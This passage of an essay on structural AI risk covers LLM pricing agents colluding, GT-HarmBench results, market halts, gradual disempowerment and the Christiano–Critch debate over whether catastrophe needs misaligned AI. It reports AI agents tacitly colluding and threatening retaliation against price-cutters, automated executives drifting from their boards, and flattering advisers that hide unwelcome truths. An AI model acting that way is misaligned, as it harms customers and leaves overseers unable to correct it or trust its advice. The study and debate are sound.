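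Lee's results are less reassuring, because they show that four sellers can still collude strongly with some models. Each seller ran on a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek. When all four used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% with Google's Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT gained nothing, but only because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost customers.

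Mixing the models made no significant difference to collusion on average. But markets that included Gemini were more collusive than markets in which the same models competed only with copies of themselves, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others could follow. Gemini then earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. A regulator who fined the first firm to raise its price would often fine one that had profited less than its rivals.

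Some sellers may keep setting prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies this mathematically. In its model, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, costs are zero and nobody can charge more than $1. AI agents hold the price at $1 by threatening to retaliate against anyone who undercuts them. One seller then switches to a simple manual strategy that, over time, earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have.

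If N sellers compete, and the one that switches was earning no more than the median, the price falls to roughly (1 + ln N)/N dollars. That is 33 cents with ten sellers and less than 6 cents with a hundred, although the proof fixes the price only up to a constant factor. The agents' original strategies were in equilibrium, so no seller could earn more by switching, and the one that switches can earn at most a small share of the market. If the other sellers still charged high prices most of the time, it could undercut them and earn more than that, so prices must have come down.

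When several people set prices by hand, the result no longer depends on how the AI agents behave. With M people, the long-run average price is at most M/e^(M−1) dollars, which is 41 cents for three people and 9 cents for five.

The result for a single person assumes that the agents stick to strategies they chose before the person took over. If they can work out who is setting prices by hand and change their strategies in response, the price can stay close to $1 however many sellers there are. Collina and colleagues think that more capable agents may be able to do this, so a single person could provide less protection as AI improves.

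### Evidence from real markets

These simulations leave out much of what disturbs prices in practice, such as new competitors, changing costs and managers who override the software. Some evidence comes from real markets, but most of it is about older kinds of pricing software. One study that Lee reviews found that in German local markets with two petrol stations, profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Another found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

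Language models now set some real prices. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to provide large-scale public data. It is reasonable to expect some of the same behaviour outside the laboratory, especially in small markets where sellers can see one another's prices, but nobody yet knows how much it is costing customers.

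Evidence is mixed on whether telling models not to collude helps. Lee describes an experiment in which a written prohibition failed to reduce collusion but outside enforcement succeeded, while Keppo and colleagues found that models did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. Firms would have little reason to add such an instruction if it reduced their profits. An American antitrust official quoted by Fish and colleagues has warned firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but prosecutors would still need a law that the firms had broken.

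### Advising both sides

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on interactions where failure is more dangerous than it is in markets. They selected the risks that involve several parties from a public catalogue of AI risks and had GPT-5.1 turn them into 1,535 short scenarios. Each scenario gives two parties the same two kinds of choice and has the structure of a standard game from game theory.

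In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, and the defence minister of a rival state faces the same decision. The two states face a prisoner's dilemma, like the firms that automate too much. The same model advises each minister separately, and the test measures whether its two recommendations lead to the best combined result.

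Across 15 models, they did so 61% of the time. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas like the one about weapons and 77% in games of Chicken, where the worst result comes when neither side gives way. In games where both sides would gain most from cooperating and neither could gain by betraying the other, the rate was still only 57%, because a side that cooperated alone would do badly. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best combined result 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast reached it 2% of the time.

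Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate in prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemmas as numbers alone, models chose the self-interested option about 91% of the time.

Cobben and colleagues also tried adding institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side raised the rate from 62% to 93%. Messages and contracts helped a little overall but made the game of Chicken more dangerous. Once a model learned that the other side would give way, it often recommended pressing ahead. The other side's model did the same, so the share of games ending in disaster rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

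In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side still gains by betraying the other after a mediator has recommended cooperation, so a purely self-interested adviser would ignore the recommendation. The models mostly seem to have followed it anyway. That is encouraging, but the mediator's success depends on the models' willingness to comply, which a client could change by giving them a different instruction.

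A model can also score low while serving the person it advises well. A minister who wants the strongest possible position might think Grok gave the better advice. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models with each other, results were 6 points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A minister whose adviser kept losing out would have good reason to replace it, much as a board has reason to drop slow meetings when its rivals do. Aligning each model more closely with its own client could therefore lower the score.

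These results are limited evidence of what deployed systems would do. The models, none newer than 2025, only gave advice in fictional situations. Each decision was made only once, while real states deal with each other repeatedly. There was little sign in the reasoning records that the models had noticed they were being tested, but an invented arms race still isn't equivalent to a real one.

### Wouldn't people do the same?

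People fall into all these traps too. Managers keep prices high without signing an agreement, and states have run arms races without AI. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills cut prices more often and earned less. GT-HarmBench has no human comparison group, so real ministers might do better or worse than 61%.

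This reply is right about the incentives, and it suggests that existing remedies may still work. Keppo and colleagues point out that authorities already judge tacit collusion between people by what firms do, because no one can observe what executives are thinking. Authorities can apply the same test to firms that use AI.

But faster reactions can change the outcome even when the incentives stay the same. In Lee's market, if rivals take ten rounds to notice a price cut, the seller that made it gains $1.40 per potential customer before they respond. They would have to retaliate for 12 rounds to cancel out that gain. If they notice after one round, two rounds of retaliation are enough. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes can therefore make collusion stable in markets where people would have undercut each other. Speed causes a different problem in a crash, when prices can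 collapse before anyone with the authority to step in understands what is happening.

### When can a pause help?

A trading halt can break a feedback loop even if nobody knows which program is responsible. During the five seconds when E-Mini trading stopped, the programs could no longer sell to one another, and buyers had time to return. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that share prices kept falling steeply after the futures halt, and that the stock market had no similar function. CME has an obvious interest in praising its own system, and prices might have recovered on their own, but the timing makes its explanation plausible.

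The stock market already had a halt for very large falls, but the SEC noted that the Dow Jones index's drop to 9.16% below the previous day's close was not enough to trigger it. Regulators then added halts for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explained that exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Even after this change, on August 24, 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets such as shares, diverged from the value of those assets.

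Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, in which traders submit their orders before any trades go through, so that being a millisecond faster brings no advantage. They prefer this to taxing high-frequency trading, because the firms would probably pass the cost on to slower investors.

Trading halts work in financial markets because an exchange can stop everyone at once, trouble quickly shows up as a change in price, and a few seconds' delay does little harm. Tacit collusion gives no such signal, because prices may stay high for years and a regulator would have to estimate what they would have been under competition. When AI agents from different companies interact by email or through websites, there may be no single operator who can stop them all, or even see that they are part of the same loop.

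Military systems are harder to pause than trading systems. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but two hostile states have no shared body that can pause both their systems, and the state that pauses first may leave itself open to attack. They could agree in advance to pause together when certain warning signs appear, but each would need to confirm within seconds that the other had stopped.

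## What happens to people's influence when their work is no longer needed?

Much of people's influence comes from being needed. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, and an employer that can't easily replace its staff has a reason to treat them well. These reasons hold even when nobody strikes or threatens to. If AI systems take over the work, people could lose this influence over the course of decades, even if every system does what its principal wants.

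### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these institutions can't run without human work and thought.
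3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems will be better than people at earning the rewards.
5. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently. In the worst case they might not survive.

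Kulveit and colleagues say people can gradually lose influence even if each AI system follows the goals it was given, because firms and governments have their own reasons to replace people.

The argument depends most on the idea that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. History only partly supports this, since slave-owners needed other people's labour and used violence to get it. Work gives leverage to people who can refuse to do it, so the argument applies best to countries where workers can quit, organise and vote.

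Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers get their money from work. Earning a wage therefore gives people some influence over what firms produce, because they choose what to buy. People who lose their wages lose that influence unless they get money from somewhere else.

Firms have several reasons to replace workers with AI quickly. They can copy an AI system at once, but training a person takes years. They pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but few equivalents apply to software. Students may also avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer qualified applicants and more reason to automate. Rising wages wouldn't prove that workers were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before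 machines can do every task.

Governments need people not only to pay taxes but also to apply the law and serve as soldiers and police. Those soldiers and police could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. An automated police force would not refuse, and with enough surveillance it might stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue, and politicians would still pass the laws, but they might rely on AI systems to draft them and to explain existing law.

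The claim about culture is more speculative. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out along with their followers. AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas without human followers, so that limit could weaken. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney then entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, and people could still choose what to read and watch. But their tastes come partly from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of it has some influence over what they choose.

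People usually expect these institutions to keep one another in check, with governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can spread damage from one institution to another. For example, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the government just when it no longer needs them.

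This shows that losses can spread from one institution to another, but not that they must. Voters who still control their government could use it to protect their incomes before wages fall very far. Whether they succeeded would depend on how much influence they had left.

### What a strike would cost

A hypothetical country has a national income of $1 trillion, half of which goes to workers as wages. The government taxes wages at 30%, which brings in $150 billion. If a tenth of the workers stop working in protest, the government loses $15 billion, or 1.5% of national income.

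Now suppose that AI makes the country ten times richer, but that wages fall to 5% of national income. Workers still earn $500 billion between them, so they are no poorer than before. A strike by a tenth of them still costs the government $15 billion, but this is now only 0.15% of national income:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Wages | $500 billion | $500 billion |
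| Tax lost if a tenth of workers withdraw | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Loss as a share of national income | 1.5% | 0.15% |

A government that would once have negotiated with its people can wait instead if it no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment: people may live well, but they have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, for instance because data centre operators outbid them for land and energy.

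The calculation leaves out the output that the strikers would have produced, which matters a great deal if nobody else can do their jobs. A few hundred technicians who keep the power stations running could have enormous leverage even if wages were 1% of national income. But if AI could take over the strikers' jobs within a day at the same cost, a strike would achieve little even if wages were still half of national income. Leverage could therefore disappear before wages do, and official pay statistics would not show it.

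### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, focusing on the incentives of governments and large companies. They say these organisations look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten their hold on power, by voting or by revolting. AI that replaces most labour would remove the first reason. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists have described in countries rich in oil or minerals.

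A preference for human workers may not be enough to save their jobs. For example, most parents would still want a human teacher for their children. But governments fund schools partly because educated adults earn more and pay more tax, and parents without wages couldn't pay the teacher themselves.

Competition between states has concentrated power at some times and spread it at others. Drago and Laine cite an example from a study of how technology changes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and power became concentrated. Power spread out again with iron, which was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers. In their view, modern states have given people education and freedom partly because states that did so were richer and stronger, and AI could end that advantage.

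Pensioners don't fit this theory well. Most of them no longer work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, and governments that try to cut pensions often lose votes at the next election. Votes can evidently protect people who produce little. But pensioners also have working children, and they live among taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves. If almost nobody worked, people would have only their votes to protect them.

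Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If the share from AI companies rose toward those levels, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. This indicator seems useful because governments already publish the figures, but it would miss a government that taxed AI companies lightly and did what they asked.

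### What happened in oil states?

In political science, a rentier state is one that gets most of its income from a natural resource. Its ruler can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and money, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government and less power to force the ruler to grant one. Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* rely on a comparison with rentier states, so it matters whether oil money really has this effect.

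Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that oil and other natural resources do not make countries more authoritarian. A country with oil might be a dictatorship for reasons that long predate its oil, and comparing it with countries that have no oil would then give the wrong answer. They therefore collected data going back to 1800 and statistically compared each country with its own past. They found no sign that resources had the supposed effect, and judged that 45 of 53 states that relied on natural resources had either benefited or been unaffected.

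Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and dictatorship depended on the period. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, so most of the two centuries of data could show little about oil's effect. In the developing world, foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 worth per person as oil producers, the rate was five times as high.

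They also found a flaw in the count of 53 states. Most of these oil states became more democratic over time, but countries without oil made much more progress.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger case, because the effect appears when the theory predicts it, once governments rather than foreign companies receive the money. Some doubt remains because many of the largest producers are in the Middle East, and comparing each country with its own past can't rule out something else that changed in the region around 1980. Ross (2013) reviewed the wider research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

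Many people propose that governments capture the profits of AI to make up for lost wages, but oil began to hold back democracy when governments captured its profits. However, that finding is about dictatorships surviving, and it doesn't show that oil money turns democracies into dictatorships. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

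Norway is the best-known success. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and it already had capable officials and little corruption. It put much of the oil money into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised Norway's finance ministry, warns that other countries may find this hard to copy because they would need similar institutions first.

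Even Norway is an imperfect test, because only about 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil and the government still depends mainly on people who work and pay taxes. Norway's record gives good reason to think that a healthy democracy can manage a windfall, but there is no example yet of what happens when a democracy doesn't need its people's work at all.

Dictatorships with similar amounts of oil can treat people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s and later earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when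 they fear a revolt. If so, automated police are more worrying than the loss of tax revenue, because they would weaken the threat of revolt that made some of these rulers generous.

Oil also does economic damage that AI might not. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, discusses how a resource boom can drive up a country's currency and make its other industries uncompetitive, which is known as Dutch disease. AI should make many industries more productive. That could leave a country much richer than a typical oil state, but it wouldn't give the government any more reason to listen to people.

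### American pay and jobs in 2026

If people's economic leverage is shrinking, the first signs might appear in the share of income that goes to workers. In the United States, that share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, which reproduces the bureau's data, shows that the share was 1.6% lower in the third quarter than a year before, a fall of a little under one percentage point.

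Labour's measured share depends on what statisticians count. *US Workers' Share of Output Hits Record Low* puts it at about 54.1% on a measure used by Federal Reserve economists, and closer to 51% of gross domestic income on data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The United States today is therefore close to the imaginary country that pays half its income in wages, and far from one that pays 5%.

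Most of the decline came too early for today's AI to have caused it. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that in 2022 labour's share of American income was already at its lowest since the Great Depression (Jayakumar, 2026, *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*). The share averaged 55.6% for this decade up to late 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so it had fallen a long way before the latest record. GDN Online attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Kulveit and colleagues say the share stayed near 60% for over a century, which fits some historical data, but the bureau's figures show a less steady starting point.

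Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. That share shrinks whenever pay grows more slowly than output, and productivity has been growing quickly.

Payroll growth also slowed sharply in the first half of 2026, according to *US Workers' Share of Output Hits Record Low*.

Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that AI would affect hiring before it led to mass layoffs. They expected large firms to stop hiring junior staff first, because that is easier than firing people, and to replace more senior staff later as AI improved. But a company that hired too many people during the pandemic or faced higher interest rates would also cut hiring before it cut staff. Total payroll figures can't separate these causes or show whether junior office jobs were affected. Better tests would be to compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that didn't, and to check whether hiring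 recovers when interest rates fall.

### Won't people own the machines?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, objects that the economic argument leaves out income from ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, everything they produce becomes income for their owners, who are people. Owners who know nothing about investing could have AI do it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies would push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

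Davidson accepts that this could leave most of the wealth with a few people. How many others lost out would depend on who owned what. Take a country of 100 people in which ten own 90% of the capital and everyone earns the same wage. The other 90 people's share of national income would change as follows if wages fell from 50% of the total to 5%:

| Income of the other 90 people, as a share of national income | Wages are 50% | Wages are 5% | Wages are 5%, and the government shares out half of all capital income equally |
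|---|---|---|---|
| From wages | 45% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| From capital | 5% | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| From the government | 0% | 0% | 42.75% |
| Total | 50% | 14% | 52% |

Without a tax, the 90 people's share of national income falls from half to about a seventh, although every dollar still belongs to a person. With a 50% tax on income from capital, they end up slightly better off than when they worked. This supports Davidson's point, because redistribution can solve the financial problem. But the government now provides more than four fifths of their income, and a future government could stop paying.

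Defenders of the argument have replied that ordinary people often can't invest where returns are highest. For years, the law kept most Americans and Canadians from buying shares in the leading AI companies, which were private. When such a company sells shares to the public, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, but the gains up to that point have gone to earlier investors.

Richer investors may also keep pulling ahead. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell discusses Thomas Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, because they could hire better managers and had access to more investments. Over 30 years, money grows tenfold at 8% a year but only about fourfold at 5%. AI could give small investors much better advice, but it can't get them into deals open only to large funds.

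Davidson's supporters pointed out that these rules would hold back AI systems at least as much as people. The rules are a reason to expect concentrated wealth, but they don't explain how people as a whole would lose that wealth.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people could keep living off their capital in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start. Kulveit and colleagues cite his example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' wealth was tied up in land, while new wealth came from factories. An investor today could likewise own a broad slice of the stock market and miss the companies that matter in twenty years. The aristocrats lost power to other people, though, so the example shows that owners can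 be overtaken, but not that machines would overtake them.

A more serious problem is that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. This is already true, and Davidson asked why it should matter more once people live on capital instead of wages. It matters more because being able to work insures people against losing what they own. Someone who loses their savings at 40 can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing to fall back on. If nobody can earn a living, everyone is in the pensioner's position, and one bad government could do lasting damage. People would then depend on courts and legislatures while having less leverage over both.

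People can also own something without controlling it. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name. Centuries ago the monarch could help set taxes and could spend the money, but today's king can do neither. Owners of AI companies might similarly keep their titles while automated managers made the decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a board overrules its AI and the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better. The board would still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but using that right would be expensive.

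Critics answered that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. This is a fair objection to the example but a weaker one to the general point, since people who save through large funds routinely let the fund's managers vote their shares. They still receive the profits, which may be enough for someone who mainly wants a comfortable life, at least while the payments continue.

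The capital-ownership objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that income would simply flow to machines, but most people would still be vulnerable to whoever controls the wealth and the state. Whether those few could lose control themselves is a separate question that depends partly on how well their AI systems serve them.

### Shared ownership and stronger rights

If wealth goes to owners, one response is to make everyone an owner. A public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens, much as Norway's fund holds investments bought with oil money. But even $300,000 per person, at a 3% return, would pay only about $9,000 a year, too little to live on in Norway. Giving every American that stake would take about $100 trillion, while a company worth $1 trillion, divided equally among them, would come to only about $3,000 each. The fund would probably have to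 start while AI companies were still a small part of the economy, so that people shared in the growth.

Shares held in people's own names would be harder to take away than a basic income, which a legislature can cut in any budget. But people who needed money would sell them, and the shares could end up with the rich again. A fund whose shares nobody could sell would avoid this, but it would give whoever ran it a great deal of power. Splitting it into several independent funds and letting people choose between them would reduce that danger somewhat.

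Drago and Laine also propose keeping people economically useful. They recommend developing AI that makes workers more productive before AI that replaces them, and later giving everyone AI systems that serve them personally. But they also expect companies to find that people slow AI systems down and make the results worse. Tools that help workers would delay the loss of leverage, perhaps for long enough to matter, but a firm would drop the workers once AI did better without them.

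Personal AI systems might be a longer-lasting remedy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could argue for people's interests as fast as decisions are made. A citizen's delegate could read every draft law and object to the clauses that would harm that citizen. But officials would need a reason to listen, and they could easily ignore a million well-argued objections if the people behind them couldn't vote the government out.

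This makes political rights more important than money. Norway had a functioning democracy before it had oil, and a country following its example would strengthen elections, courts and the press before AI profits became the government's main income. It could also require human officers to approve the use of force against citizens, which would preserve some of the leverage people have because soldiers can refuse orders. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that more direct democracy could leave a government more exposed to manipulated public opinion.

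They think that limits on AI would mostly delay the problem. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. The most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least say. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, is very uncertain about how likely such scenarios are and which remedies would work.

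Davidson thinks that much of this work can wait, because a gradual loss would be visible as it happened, and by then people would understand it better and have more capable AI to help them respond. Waiting is sensible for the details, since nobody can yet design taxes for a future economy. It is riskier for the basic rights, because people would have less and less bargaining power to demand them. In the imaginary country, a strike for a guaranteed share of AI profits would cost the government ten times as much of national income before the change as after it.

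## Do the catastrophic versions depend on misaligned AI after all?

A critic could accept every mechanism described so far and still doubt that any of them ends in catastrophe. People recover from price wars, market crashes and years of low wages. For people to lose control permanently, the critic argues, AI systems would have to stop working for their owners. If that is right, structural pressure matters mainly because it leads people to put up with misaligned AI.

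### Which decision kills the shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in 2021, soon after Critch published his story of the production web. He thought the machines in the story were misaligned in the ordinary way. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate, trade with one another and reinvest heavily, but argued that a firm serving its shareholders would do all of this too, and would then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted.

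Christiano asked which decision by an aligned AI chief executive would leave its own shareholders without food or air. If machines can still build factories and supply electricity, firms that work for people should put as much effort into farmland and oxygen. An executive that foresaw disaster should also warn its board, if only to get help preventing it.

Critch answered with the example of the automated chief executive whose board tells it to stop checking in. He said Christiano was treating alignment as all-or-nothing, when it comes in degrees. In his example, each board knowingly gives up a little alignment to keep pace with competitors. The board gets no warning because it has cancelled the meetings where it would have heard one.

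Christiano thought this executive was a clear example of misalignment. Alignment research is meant to prevent a system from keeping its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner wants.

Christiano is right that the story lacks a step. Cancelling routine meetings explains why a company makes more choices its board would regret, but not why the company uses up the oxygen. An executive trying to do what the board wanted would call an emergency meeting. But Critch is right that the board accepted the drift knowingly, so it would learn nothing new from reading the executive's goals.

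Another participant suggested that the two disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. If a few people can correct the system in two days, it has drifted only slightly, and the problem is that competition doesn't leave them two days to do it. If a check-in takes as much human effort as the original training, the system was badly misaligned to start with.

Another example answers Christiano's question better. Suppose a hundred firms each emit 1% of a pollutant that will make their region uninhabitable. Each chief executive warns the board of this, but adds that closing the firm's plants would bankrupt it and cut the pollution by only 1%. Every board keeps its plants open. The shareholders, who live there, lose their homes even though all the executives were honest and did what their boards wanted.

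This disaster doesn't require misaligned AI, but it does require a hundred well-informed boards to fail to agree and every government not to intervene. Another critic of Critch's story found that hard to believe. The United States and its allies produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. Governments this powerful regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and there are few enough of them to bargain with one another. The critic thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, but granted that the US and China might still knowingly take enormous gambles.

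Critch was less hopeful, and put the chance that a race between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more. He put the chance that a single system would take over the world at about 3%. Both figures are personal estimates, and he said they had come down over the previous three years.

### A million decisions at 99.99%

Critch also warned against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned". If each decision independently has a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance that a million decisions in a row are all safe is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

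The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a prediction of catastrophe only if the errors are independent and any single error is fatal. Changing either assumption changes the answer completely:

| Errors in a million decisions, each 99.99% safe | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent, and any error is fatal | Practically zero |
| Shared by blocks of 10,000 decisions that all go right or all go wrong, and any error is fatal | 99% |
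| Independent, but people can repair 999 errors in 1,000 | 90% |

Shared errors are still a concern. In the second row, the remaining 1% is mostly the case where 10,000 decisions go wrong together, which may be much harder to repair than 100 scattered mistakes.

Critch was talking about degrees of alignment, however, so it may be fairer to read his numbers as a claim about drift. Suppose each decision moves a company 0.0001 units away from what its board wants. If the moves go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and after a million decisions the company is typically about 0.1 units off course. If they all go in the same direction, it is 100 units off. Competition pushes in one direction, toward speed and output, so this version of the argument is more convincing. But a board that corrected course every thousand decisions would never be more than 0.1 units off. The small errors endanger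 Critch's boards only because the boards gave up correcting them.

### How much does it cost to stay in charge?

Competition can squeeze people out only if keeping them in charge is expensive. Christiano thought it would be very cheap. Imagine an owner who reinvests 95% of the returns on their wealth while everyone else reinvests 99%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of returns reinvested, the loss is closer to a third:

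| Returns the owner reinvests (everyone else: 99%) | Part of the original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

Even the owner in the last row ends up about a hundred times richer than before, because the economy has grown vastly larger while their share of it has fallen to 1% of what it was, so thrift alone wouldn't starve anyone. Christiano thought war and insecure property rights were more plausible dangers, since a rival with most of the world's wealth might take the rest.

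Critch thought that organisations that care only about growth would have a further advantage. The parts of rival countries that maximise production might cooperate with one another better than the countries do, and so outgrow everyone who cares about anything else. Christiano asked how this would work. If American and Chinese widget makers compete, an American firm that gives its methods away will do worse than one that sells them, so competition should eliminate the firm that gives them away. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But firms that serve people could make the same agreement, so it doesn't explain why they would be outgrown.

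A later exchange about the gradual disempowerment argument of Kulveit and colleagues illustrated more clearly how keeping people in control could make a team less competitive. A defender of the argument imagined two teams of people and AI systems. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender expected the first team to survive, but with its people no longer in charge.

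A critic replied that if AI is aligned, the second team gives up almost nothing, because its AI can compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use what it gains. The team is at a serious disadvantage only if it must first work out how to align its AI. Suppose the team is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and alignment takes a month's work with an even chance of success. The team would then still be ahead one time in three, and its AI would be aligned in half of those cases. Its chance of winning with people in charge would fall from one in two to one in six.

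That month is a single delay, and a recurring one would do more damage. A team that falls 1% further behind every week is only 7% of its rival's size after five years. Requiring human approval for every important decision causes a recurring delay, but keeping the right to decide how to use the profits does not. The critic is therefore persuasive about ultimate ownership, and the defender about day-to-day control. It is less clear whether owners who have given up day-to-day control can still exercise their ownership, especially if they no longer understand the business.

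### Davidson's three conditions

Davidson, who had argued that people would still own the machines, wrote in notes he described as very rough that he knew of no gradual disempowerment scenario that met three conditions at once. The scenario must not depend crucially on misaligned AI. All people must lose power, including the few at the top. It must also be about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI.

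Davidson accepted that most people could lose their influence. He doubted the final step, in which the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies lose theirs too. If their AI systems are aligned, honest advice from those systems should alert them to the danger. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Even if they failed to cooperate, they might sit out the competition in a bunker and later take back whatever their AI systems had won for them.

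Davidson guessed that everyone losing control to aligned AI was about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If the chance of those were 20%, the chance of losing control to aligned AI would be 2%. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objected that a scenario doesn't have to be as likely as an AI takeover to be worth worrying about. Davidson agreed and softened his wording. A 2% chance of losing control forever would justify a good deal of work, but a guess made after two days' reading is weak evidence.

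Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, developers know how to make AI truthful, but customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political allies. Companies then stop offering systems that say unwelcome things, including about the companies. Governments want AI that justifies their policies. When danger approaches, the people in charge have no honest adviser left.

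He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful in work that people can check, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Developers could also keep truthful models for their own use. These are good reasons for doubt, but leaders have often chosen flatterers when they could have had frank human advisers.

### Aligned by what standard?

It is hard to tell whether the flattering adviser is aligned, because it gives its user what they ask for today but withholds what they would later wish they had known. Much of the disagreement comes from this kind of ambiguity.

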